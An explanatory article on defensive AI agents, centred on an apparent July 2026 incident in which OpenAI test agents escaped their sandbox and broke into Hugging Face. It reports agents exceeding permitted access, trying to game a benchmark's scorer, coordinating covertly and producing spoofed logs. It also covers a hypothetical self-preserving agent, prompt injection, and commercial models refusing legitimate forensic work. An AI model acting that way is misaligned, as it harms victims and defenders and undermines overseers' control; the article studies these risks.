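# Deploying defensive AI agents to detect and counter harmful AI agents

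## What is a defensive AI agent?

A defensive AI agent is an AI agent that a person or organisation deploys to detect, block, isolate, bargain with or disable other AI agents that cause harm. Its operator, meaning whoever runs it, can be a bank, online platform, other firm, household or government. Much of the research so far is about break-ins to computer networks, but the idea also applies to payment fraud, scams and extortion.

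The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) proposes treating agency as a matter of degree. A system counts as more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and revises its own plans, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society, similarly defines an agent as a system that plans towards goals, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" in a wider sense, generally to mean several coordinated agents that divide a task and work on it for long periods.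 The common core is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with little human input at each step.

### How an agent comes to do harm

A harmful agent is an AI agent that causes harm, whether its user intends the harm, its instructions are faulty, or it pursues a goal nobody gave it.

A harmful agent is easiest to picture as a criminal's tool. A fraudster might have an agent write to thousands of people while posing as their bank, answer those who reply and persuade them to move their savings. On a larger scale, *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon et al., 2026) describes a September 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations. The AI company Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group that had used Anthropic's own coding agent. Agents did roughly 80 to 90% of the work.

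A badly instructed assistant does harm that nobody wanted. If a user tells it to make sure of a table for Saturday night, it might book one at a dozen restaurants and cancel none, leaving eleven of them holding tables for guests who never come. The user forgot to state a limit that any human assistant would have taken for granted. Agents can also do unintended harm by making simple mistakes. In 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but they still make mistakes.

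An agent may also pursue a goal that isn't in any of its instructions. In a hypothetical case, a household agent manages a family's electricity contract, and its training has left it with a tendency to keep itself running. When the family cancels the service, the agent opens a new account in their name and continues operating. In a real case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no one had ordered the attack.

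These sources of harm can mix. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. It can make an honest person's assistant act for a criminal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the emerging threats to people who give agents wide permissions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a 2025 attack in which intruders took over their targets' own agents and used them to manage the theft of data. A bank that sees a strange transfer cannot tell from the transfer alone whether it came from a hijacked assistant or a fraudster's own agent. The difference matters because a phone call to the owner may be enough to stop a hijacked assistant but will not stop a fraudster.

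### What separates a defender from other protections

A fixed filter applies the same rule or score to each item, then takes one of a few actions its makers specified beforehand. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes agents as resting on the premise that software need not be limited to actions a human operator has explicitly defined. A defensive agent can instead look up the sender's other accounts, ask for more evidence, wait, or choose a response to suit the case. Because of this flexibility, the operator can no longer list in advance everything the agent might do.

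Some systems fall between the two. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) added a "Guardian Agent" to groups of cooperating agents. It intercepted the messages between the others and ended the run as soon as one of them behaved adversarially. Attacks succeeded less often for every model tested, though some still got through. The guardian did not seem to make the agents' plans worse. Across 500 attack-free runs in each environment, an AI judge scored the plans at 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it, not a significant difference. The guardian judges conduct flexibly, but its only response is to stop everything, which is tolerable in a simulation but would work poorly in a live system such as a bank's.

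A safeguard built into an AI model restrains only that model. Developers restrict the training data, the outputs or who may use the system, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) contrasts these preset limits with defensive systems that actively thwart an attack. Safeguards are weakest in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Small teams can remove the safeguards from these models at low cost, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). A defensive agent works from outside, against agents that other people built and control, so it does not depend on those people keeping safeguards in place.

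A defensive AI agent carries out at least some steps itself, rather than only gathering information for a human analyst who makes every decision. Most current systems are closer to analysts' tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that few defensive systems run entirely without human approval, and that operators who do let them act usually limit them to low-risk tasks such as handling alerts. The survey attributes this more to caution and a wish for explainable decisions than to a lack of ability. Requiring approval does not guarantee meaningful supervision, for example when one person approves two hundred blocks an hour. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a human overseer must be able to intervene, understand the situation, have the authority to act and have a procedure to follow. They add that an agent may act faster than a person can review.

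Three familiar products show where the definition bites.

A spam filter acts directly by moving messages out of sight, but it is not an agent because it handles each message in one step and does not plan. Using a language model to read the messages improves the filter but does not make it an agent. It would become a defensive agent if it could, for example, trace a suspicious message to related accounts, ask the apparent sender through another channel whether the message was genuine, and report the accounts to their host.

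A bank's fraud model only gives each payment a score. If the bank connects the model to software that checks the customer's recent activity, sends her a question, holds the payment and releases it when she answers, the whole system is a defensive agent, and the fraud model is one of its tools. If the held payment was her rent, it was a false positive, which is a harmless agent, person or transaction that the defender treats as harmful. How often false positives occur depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

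A shopping assistant that refuses to buy from a suspicious seller is a borderline case. It is an agent, because it compares offers and makes payments, and its refusal protects both itself and its user. But its user deployed it to shop, so it should not be classified as a defensive agent unless someone gives it the job of screening sellers' agents. This distinction matters in practice because an instruction to find the lowest price can make the assistant less cautious, and a dedicated defensive agent has no such instruction.

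### What a defender may do

The possible actions run from observation to entering other people's machines. The table gives them in rising order of intrusion.

| Step | What the defender does | Who feels it | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Records activity and looks for signs of harm | Everyone whose activity it records, most of them innocent | Partly: it can delete records, but cannot recall a leak |
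| Warn | Alerts a customer, another firm or the agent's owner | The person who gets the warning and the one under suspicion | Partly: a correction can follow, though suspicion may linger |
| Block | Refuses a single message, login or payment | The sender and the intended recipient | Usually, by letting it through later; a missed deadline stays missed |
| Quarantine | Cuts an agent off from its accounts, credentials, network or computing power during an examination | The agent's user and everyone who relies on its work | Usually, by restoring access; interrupted work may be lost |
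| Negotiate | Exchanges offers with the harmful agent or the people behind it | The victim, and later victims if a payment rewards the attacker | Rarely, once money or information has changed hands |
| Counter-attack | Acts on machines that its operator does not own and has no permission to enter | The owners of those machines, who may have done nothing wrong | Often not, and the operator may never learn of the damage |

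Monitoring is the mildest step, but it has drawbacks. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a security agent that monitors the devices in a home. Someone must monitor that agent too, and others with access to its records may use them in ways the household never agreed to. Two tools make monitoring more precise. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. It disturbs few ordinary users because they have little reason to touch it. An agent identifier is a cryptographically verifiable credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend such identifiers for agents that deal with power, water and other critical services, because operators of these services have almost no data on what agents do.

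Quarantining an agent stops everything it was doing, including any useful work, whereas a block stops only one act. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on agents, Jennifer Tang explains that cutting off an agent that behaves oddly is harder than it looks, because the operator needs a baseline of normal behaviour, continuous monitoring against it, and some idea of what to do after an alarm. Leading firms probably have the baseline and the monitoring already. Most small businesses and ordinary users do not, so they will tend to rent a defender or rely on the one their bank or platform runs.

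Negotiation ranks above quarantine in this order, even though talking to an attacker doesn't involve entering anyone's system, because the defender is dealing with an adversary in the victim's name and its concessions may bind the victim. The order ranks responses by how intrusive they are, and a less intrusive response can still do more damage. For example, blocking a firm's payroll on a Friday can hurt more people than quarantining one of its agents for an hour.

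An operator can take measures up to quarantine within systems it controls, or ask the company that controls the systems involved to act. Before a counter-attack, or hack-back, it also needs attribution, which means correctly establishing who or what is behind the attack. The attacker may be working through a computer that belongs to a third party, such as a hospital or a school, which would bear the damage.

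### Defenders as a form of societal adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues divide responses to AI into two broad approaches, which helps show where defensive agents fit. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI systems developers build and who can get them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by releasing it in stages. Societal adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the resulting harm. They compare this to climate policy, which involves both cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that still comes. They expect the capability-modifying approach to weaken as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later one company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

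Their framework follows harm along a causal chain with five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In their running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's staff. That is the use. The initial harm occurs if the emails get the criminal into the company's files. The impact comes later, when he sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a state that copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses. Adaptation can break the chain in three places:

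- Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, by making it harder or more costly. The company can make staff contact details difficult to find, and the state can threaten punishment.
- Defence accepts that the use happens and reduces the chance or size of the initial harm, through staff training, warnings on suspect emails or tight limits on who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy accepts the initial harm and reduces its consequences. The company might have kept misleading documents among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what he bought.

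The example involves a human criminal, but the framework also applies without one. Bernardi and colleagues note that when people lose control of an AI system there may be no "user", and that "operation" would then be the more general word. An agent with a goal nobody gave it therefore fits the same chain.

Defensive agents fall mostly under defence, but the category of an action can depend on its timing. Quarantining the agent that sends the emails is defence if it happens before anyone replies, but remedy if it happens after the theft, to stop the files from spreading further. Negotiation is usually remedy, because it tends to start when the attacker already holds something the victim wants back. Counter-attack can also be remedy, though its supporters may hope that it deters attackers too. Bernardi and colleagues class a credible threat of punishment as avoidance, because it influences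 attackers before they act. Such a threat only works on an attacker who weighs the cost, which an assistant hijacked by a prompt injection probably doesn't do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the field differently, into delaying the spread of dangerous cyber capabilities (the only category outside adaptation), defending targets by hardening them, detecting hostile agents, and disrupting them.

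Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments give AI companies incentives to build defensive AI and provide access to it. The most advanced systems may be ahead of widely available ones, and defenders could use that lead to find and fix weaknesses first. This would shift the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it. The lead may be short, since the Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A lead of that size helps only defenders who get the newest systems early.

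The framework classifies responses but does not test them, and Bernardi and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the merits of the specific measures they list. It also treats the spread of AI as fixed, even though each defensive agent an operator deploys adds another capable system that can make mistakes or be compromised by prompt injection. According to the Singapore Consensus, work on identifying agents has converged the most, while methods for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature, and most monitoring still happens inside individual systems. For example, a bank can monitor an agent while it is logged in to the bank, but may lose track of it once it moves to a payment platform.

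## What happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face?

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of the production systems that run its live service. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and the company had detected and analysed it "largely with AI of our own". It did not yet know who was behind the attack or which model the attackers used. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written by and for corporate security chiefs, calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. An earlier campaign, in September 2025, used Anthropic's coding agent, but people still directed it.

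### From the disclosure to the August reports

The intruders got in through the software that processes the datasets people upload. They then collected credentials and moved into several of the company's clusters, which are groups of machines that work together. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the public models, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data.

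On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own agents. It had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well agents find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the filters it uses in its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks.

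OpenAI took several days to recognise that its own agents had carried out the attack. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The AI-assisted analysis had established much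 of what the attackers did, but the two companies identified who was responsible by sharing information.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to concern ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. Dubach warns against treating those datasets as the full extent of the intrusion in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents also got into an internal database, service credentials and a small set of source-code repositories, and they gained permission to change some of the code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped.

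On 26 August two more reports appeared, one by OpenAI and one by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. After six days on OpenAI's premises, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents, which were supposed to work separately, had coordinated on an improvised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the report found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

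The investigators also disagreed with Hugging Face about the agents' motive. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, but the investigators believed they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. A victim can see from its logs which files an intruder opened, but it is much harder to work out why from the logs.

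### How early did the alarm come?

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security alerts. The company says this system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals, but its disclosure does not give the time of the first alert. The agents entered the production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, so they had the weekend to take credentials and spread. OpenAI says they took less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator-level control in several clusters. CyberScoop concluded that detection worked, but too late to stop the loss.

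The weak point seems to have been alerting the people on duty. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the AI security system correlated the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of the system produced signals, but nothing raised their priority, so they were never connected during the attack. The accounts disagree about whether the AI connected the signals in time, but they agree that no sufficiently urgent alert reached the staff. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which fits both accounts.

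The early signs were also faint. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the security chiefs' post-mortem, writes for the training organisation SANS that each of the first probes fell below the company's threshold for escalating an alert. In a passage of its timeline that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reports that most of the agents' actions failed, and the few that worked were hidden among thousands that did not. Defenders had to connect weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes.

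OpenAI had a similar problem. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned it that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Better detection would not have helped much on 27 June, because the tool had already detected the activity and OpenAI misjudged what it meant.

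Some of the defenses that stopped the agents inside Hugging Face did not use AI. Dubach reports that the company's access controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one record that contained 136 keys.

### What the AI did, and what people did

AI helped most in the investigation. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over the log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, extracted traces that would help recognise the same intruder elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. According to a separate account from SANS, the timelines took about a day instead of three or four. Both comparisons are estimates from experience, because no human team analysed the same log. A speedup is plausible,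 though, because reading 17,000 entries and matching them across systems is slow, repetitive work.

AI also helped decode the data the attackers sent out, much of which they had disguised. According to noze, reproducing the attackers' encoding revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a plain search of the logs. This mattered because an overlooked credential might have kept working for anyone who held a copy.

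The agents' logs had to be interpreted carefully. According to Lee, they were full of the agents' own monologues and of benchmark code that looked like malicious software. In the METR investigation, 7% of the agent transcripts examined were spoofed. That figure comes from OpenAI's side and doesn't directly measure the reliability of Hugging Face's logs, but it is a reason not to trust an agent's own record of its actions without checking it. Hugging Face got an independent check by matching the agents' logs against its own platform's records.

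Hugging Face had retrieved some of those agent logs during what it calls its "counter-intervention". They came from a program that someone else was running on a cloud service, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. Dubach notes that the company later corrected its account to say that an unknown third party had set the program up. The published summary does not make clear whether the cloud provider handed the logs over, the owner agreed, or Hugging Face entered the machine itself. Entering it without permission would count as a counter-attack, even if the company only copied files.

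Security staff did the rest of the work by conventional means. They closed the two flaws that had let the attackers in, removed the attackers' footholds, rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what could run in the clusters. They also brought in outside specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Lee writes that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell leftover benchmark code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine). Evidently, the team could not rely on the AI-assisted reconstruction enough to clean up only the machines it identified.

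The AI systems Hugging Face describes served as analysts' tools, and no defensive agent fought the attackers on its own. According to Hugging Face's disclosure, AI flagged the attack and analysed the evidence, and noze attributes the cut-off on 13 July to the security team. OpenAI's announcement credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity, which could suggest that AI agents fought off the intruders, but Hugging Face does not claim this.

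### Why the commercial models refused

Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team turned to an open-weight model. After the timeline was released, Fortune (2026) reported that the commercial models were Anthropic's. Tech Trenches and noze identify them as Claude Opus and Fable, and Tech Trenches reports that they refused much of the work, but not all of it.

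The refusals are understandable from the provider's side, because a defender trying to repair the damage and an attacker trying to reuse the code can ask what a piece of attack code does in the same words. Saying "I am responding to an incident" does little to distinguish them, since an attacker can type that too. A safeguard that relies only on the conversation must therefore either refuse some defenders or help some attackers.

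The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also meant that the attackers' data, including the stolen credentials in it, did not have to leave the company. Attackers can use the model just as freely. Tech Trenches cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

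In its disclosure, Hugging Face complained that safeguards had blocked the defender while no usage policy bound the attacker. It suspected that the attack came from either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but the developer had reduced the safeguards for a test. Stricter rules for the public versions of these models would not have prevented the attack.

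Hugging Face advised defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before an incident. It said that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its experience on to the providers. The advice suits the company's business of distributing open-weight models, but the reasoning holds for any firm that might have to analyse an attack at short notice.

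Others went further and treated the refusals as proof that American safeguards are a competitive handicap, or that defenders need unrestricted models. The blogger dyb objects that the refusals came during the clean-up. The break-in happened because the platform ran untrusted code, and it spread because one compromised machine could reach several clusters. Dyb is right that the refusals didn't cause the breach, but slow forensics can still do harm if stolen credentials stay valid while the team looks for a model that will read the logs.

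OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work, and encouraged other defenders to apply. According to Tech Trenches, the programme had launched in February 2026 and expanded in April, when OpenAI added a model that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic's comparable Cyber Verification Program lets applicants who pass a check use its models for some work that its safeguards would otherwise block. Vetting addresses the problem that safeguards cannot identify who is making a request, but it leaves the provider to decide which defenders qualify and does little for a firm that first learns of such a programme after a break-in.

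### How far one case can carry

A single intrusion can show that an attack or a defence is possible, but not how often it works. Dubach notes that one unusual test with reduced safeguards gives no estimate of how often agents will break out. Similarly, Hugging Face's alert-sorting system detected this intrusion, but one success does not show how many others such a system would miss, or how many harmless events it flags in an ordinary week. There is also no comparison with a conventional alarm on the same data, which might have detected the agents as well.

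These attackers were probably easier to notice than most. They were loud and repetitive, and, as the second SANS account points out, no one had instructed them to be stealthy. A criminal or a state would tell its agents to avoid detection, and might take far fewer than 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. It has the hardware to run large models and staff who do so every day, so it could set up GLM-5.2 in the middle of an emergency. Tech Trenches doubts that most organisations could do the same. Connecting the model to their logs, alerts and login systems would be a bigger problem for them than hardware, because a model is of little use in an investigation without those connections.

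Most of what is known about the defence comes from Hugging Face. The independent researchers from METR and Redwood studied the attacking agents' behaviour but did not evaluate Hugging Face's response. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July.

The case offers no direct evidence on whether a defensive agent should be allowed to act alone. An agent with authority to cut off suspicious access on the Saturday might have prevented most of the damage to Hugging Face. But the first signals were individually weak, and an agent that acted on signals like those every weekend might also have shut out many legitimate users. Judging whether the damage prevented would outweigh that disruption would require records from many quiet weekends as well as this one.

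## Why use AI agents as defenders?

For now, the proposal to answer harmful agents with defensive ones rests mostly on argument. Its supporters word it differently, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Harmful agents will spread despite the limits that developers and governments put on AI models.
2. Harmful agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can answer.
3. Defensive agents can match that speed and number.
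4. Operators can keep the harm that defensive agents do smaller than the harm they prevent.

If all four premises are true, defensive agents do more good than harm. That doesn't mean anyone should deploy them, because something simpler might prevent the same harm at lower cost. The argument also needs a fifth premise, that simpler protections are not enough, and it is easy to leave out.

### Will limits on models fail?

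*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls for defensive AI as a "third pillar" of American policy, alongside export controls on chips and safeguards inside models. Nouri thinks both existing pillars are weaker than they look. The Chinese company Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking many of them together. Anthropic emphasizes safety more than most developers, yet in tests its Opus 4 model broke into several computers without help. Open models of similar power are also available, and nobody can enforce rules on their use.

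*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* explains how each safeguard can fail. Removing hacking material from the training data doesn't remove a model's ability to reason about software, and an agent can look up what it lacks. Refusal training wears off if someone retrains the model. Filters tend to judge one message at a time, so they can miss an attack made up of steps that each look harmless. Access rules work until a model leaks or someone publishes an equivalent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work offline, where no provider can monitor them.

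Criminals may adopt AI agents even though the agents' unreliability is a reason to avoid them. Break-ins take stealth and discipline, and an agent that fails unpredictably can expose the attacker. The position paper argues, however, that early phishing kits were also unreliable, and criminals used them because they were profitable. An attacker can also automate the tedious parts and do the rest by hand. The September 2025 campaign, in which agents did most of the work for a state-backed group, supports this argument, although state hackers have more patience and money than an ordinary fraudster.

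The premise is sound if it is only that safeguards let some misuse through. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten fraudsters would leave defenders with a tenth of the work, so the premise is no reason to drop them, and Nouri doesn't suggest doing so.

### Are people too slow and too few?

The argument about numbers is economic. The position paper considers a skilled attacker who wants the largest total profit, whoever the victims are, and whose main constraint is human labour. Suppose an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *g*. It is profitable on average when *p* × *g* is greater than *c*. If a tailored attack costs $500 of a specialist's time and a success brings in $2,000, the attacker must succeed one time in four to break even. If an agent makes the same attempt for $1, he needs only one success in 2,000. These figures are invented, but they show why the paper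 doesn't treat agents' frequent failures as reassuring, and why small firms that were never worth a specialist's time become worth attacking. Once inside, an agent can also read the victim's files and tailor its demands to what it finds, which used to cost too much to do for every victim.

Speed is a weaker reason to use AI defenders. At Hugging Face the agents had a whole weekend, and someone woken by the alarm on Saturday could have interrupted them. In payments, however, the money can be gone in seconds, before anyone on call could respond.

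Better alarms are less helpful against a large number of attacks. One security team can deal with one intrusion over a weekend, but not with several hundred, and a dentist's practice or a village water utility has no security team at all. The case for using AI agents as defenders is therefore strongest for fast payments and for the many small targets, and weaker for a large firm with staff on call.

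### Can defenders keep up?

Nouri compares defensive AI to an immune system. A model learns from large records what normal activity and known attacks look like, then flags and contains unusual activity "before humans even know something is wrong". He would use such models in power grids, where they might notice code running silently at a substation. He would also use them in laboratories that make DNA to order, where they would check each requested sequence against known pathogens. As precedents, he cites banks' models that flag suspect payments within milliseconds and email providers' models that catch phishing that fixed rules miss.

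The immune system comparison is useful for Nouri's point that attackers adapt, as pathogens do to vaccines, so a defender that nobody updates will fail. It misleads in other ways. A body can safely kill thousands of its own cells on suspicion, but a bank's customers are not expendable. Even immune errors can do serious harm, as when the body reacts to something harmless such as pollen (an allergy) or attacks its own healthy tissue (autoimmune disease). "Normal" is also a poor guide while habits are changing. The first customer whose assistant pays her bills at three in the morning looks like an intruder, even though she has done nothing wrong. Finally, a body has one immune system, while banks, platforms and states each run their own defences and may disagree about who the intruder is.

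Nouri's precedents don't fully support his case, because a model that scores payments is fast but isn't an agent. Software repair provides better evidence. Nouri cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems found and patched flaws automatically. Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google agent that looks for unknown flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Both examples involve dealing with a flaw before an attacker can use it, which is easier than fighting an agent that is already inside a system.

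The position paper goes further and argues that defenders must train agents to attack. Finding flaws isn't enough, on its account, because a firm with a thousand flaws needs to know which ones an attacker will use and in what order. The proposal has three steps:

- Developers train attacking agents in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. An attack there either works or fails, which gives the training a clear signal.
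- They grade each version by how dangerous it is, keep it inside the range and log everything it does in records it can't alter.
- They turn what the attackers found into patches, tests and training material for separate agents that can only detect, diagnose and repair, and release only those.

The paper acknowledges that good attack data is scarce, that current agents use specialist security tools badly, and that keeping the finished skills away from criminals is hard. A more serious objection arose five months after it appeared, when OpenAI's agents broke out of the kind of test environment that serves as the paper's main protection. The paper does call for strict isolation, and a server connected to the outside falls short of that. But OpenAI is among the best-resourced developers in the world, and the proposal would have many organisations running such test environments.

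Even with equally good technology, defenders may also lag because they need assurance that it works. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that no standard methods exist for assuring the quality of AI security tools, so hospitals and utilities hesitate to install them, while attackers need no such assurance. An attacker can use an agent that fails 99 times in 100, a failure rate no hospital could accept. Nouri proposes public testing and agreed standards, with ready-made tools for school systems and small utilities. The third premise is plausible about what the technology can do, but much less so about what defenders will have installed when they need it.

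### "My good AI against your bad AI"

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has put forward the boldest version of the third premise. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the post in which he first proposed it, between tags marking the idea as not really serious. LeCun wrote that if anyone built a malevolent general AI, someone else should build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He argued that, given the same computing power, the narrow AI would win because it could devote all its resources to the fight, while the general AI would also be trying to take over the world.

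In a 2019 online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun argued for AI defenders on the grounds that "specialized machines always beat general ones". He compared the defenders to police whose "jurisdiction" covers only AI systems. In January 2024 he told TIME that badly behaved AI would meet "smarter, good AIs taking them down". The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were openly available. LeCun replied that American police keep their legal monopoly although many people own powerful weapons.

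He gave his reasons more fully that year in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that bad actors will never be far ahead because progress in AI is gradual and advances spread fast. For example, others reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, within three months. He also predicted that a propagandist's AI won't reach its target because it will have to get past the target's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will treat it as spam.

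The claim about specialists is the weakest part of the argument. It may hold against a machine that is trying to conquer the world, but a fraudster's agent is a specialist too, and an attacker needs only one vulnerability while the defender has to guard against all of them. The claim about gradual progress is more serious, and it is the main point on which LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, disagree. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agrees that many safe systems of comparable ability would help against a rogue one. But he fears that someone will find an improvement that produces a sudden jump in ability, so that for a time no comparable defender exists. He would have international organisations control the most powerful systems. This disagreement matters a great deal to anyone who relies on defensive agents to stop a catastrophe, but it matters little for everyday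 fraud, because both sides can rent or download much the same models.

### Can operators keep the harm down?

LeCun himself supplies an argument against the fourth premise. In an April talk, he said that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and called this a very bad way to produce an action (Brown University, 2026). He can hold both views because he wants to build AI differently, but then his good AI is a future system, not the defenders on sale now. However, he has underestimated language models for years, and agents now finish long tasks that a system with no grasp of consequences could not. Still, a defender that quarantines a firm's payroll software has to foresee who won't get paid, and skill at writing code is little evidence that it can.

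An operator can avoid much of this problem by permitting the defender to take only actions whose effects are small and easy to reverse. Holding a payment for an hour, for example, requires much less foresight than closing an account. That restriction makes the premise believable, although the net benefit still depends on how many honest people the defender stops for each thief.

Attackers can also compromise the defensive AI itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that this may leave an organisation that relies on it for protection open to all other attacks. Nouri acknowledges the danger and asks operators to test defensive AI by attacking it, and to inspect its suppliers as they would for any national-security system.

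### Does the proposal assume what it should deliver?

A deeper objection is that a defender must itself be trustworthy. If nobody knows how to build a powerful agent that reliably does what people want, nobody knows how to build the defender either. Bengio writes that to use AI against rogue AI "we probably need safe and aligned AI in the first place". In the 2019 debate, the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggested "protector robots" at least as well armed as the dangerous ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the protectors could also have faulty goals, and would be armed.

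LeCun proposed letting AI systems set the goals of other, equally powerful ones. He compared this to a training method in which one network learns by trying to fool a second network that judges its output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a system trained against a fixed judge doesn't reach the right result. Adding another AI to oversee the others creates the same problem in the overseer.

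Using AI agents to defend against harmful ones is less circular than it looks, because some harmful agents are built to do harm. If agents do harm because their developers can't control them, a defender built with the same methods has the same fault. But a bank that knows how to make a trustworthy agent can still face one that a fraudster built to steal. Most of the harm that banks and platforms deal with comes from agents that were built to do it.

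Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, gives the objection more weight than LeCun does. He imagines cautious developers who deploy their systems urgently, but only once they have good reason to think them safe. The safe systems would find and patch security holes before equally capable dangerous systems could exploit them, and would compete with the dangerous systems for money and allies. Karnofsky expects that making systems safe will take a lot of work. He also recognizes that a developer could easily persuade itself that its own systems are safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead.

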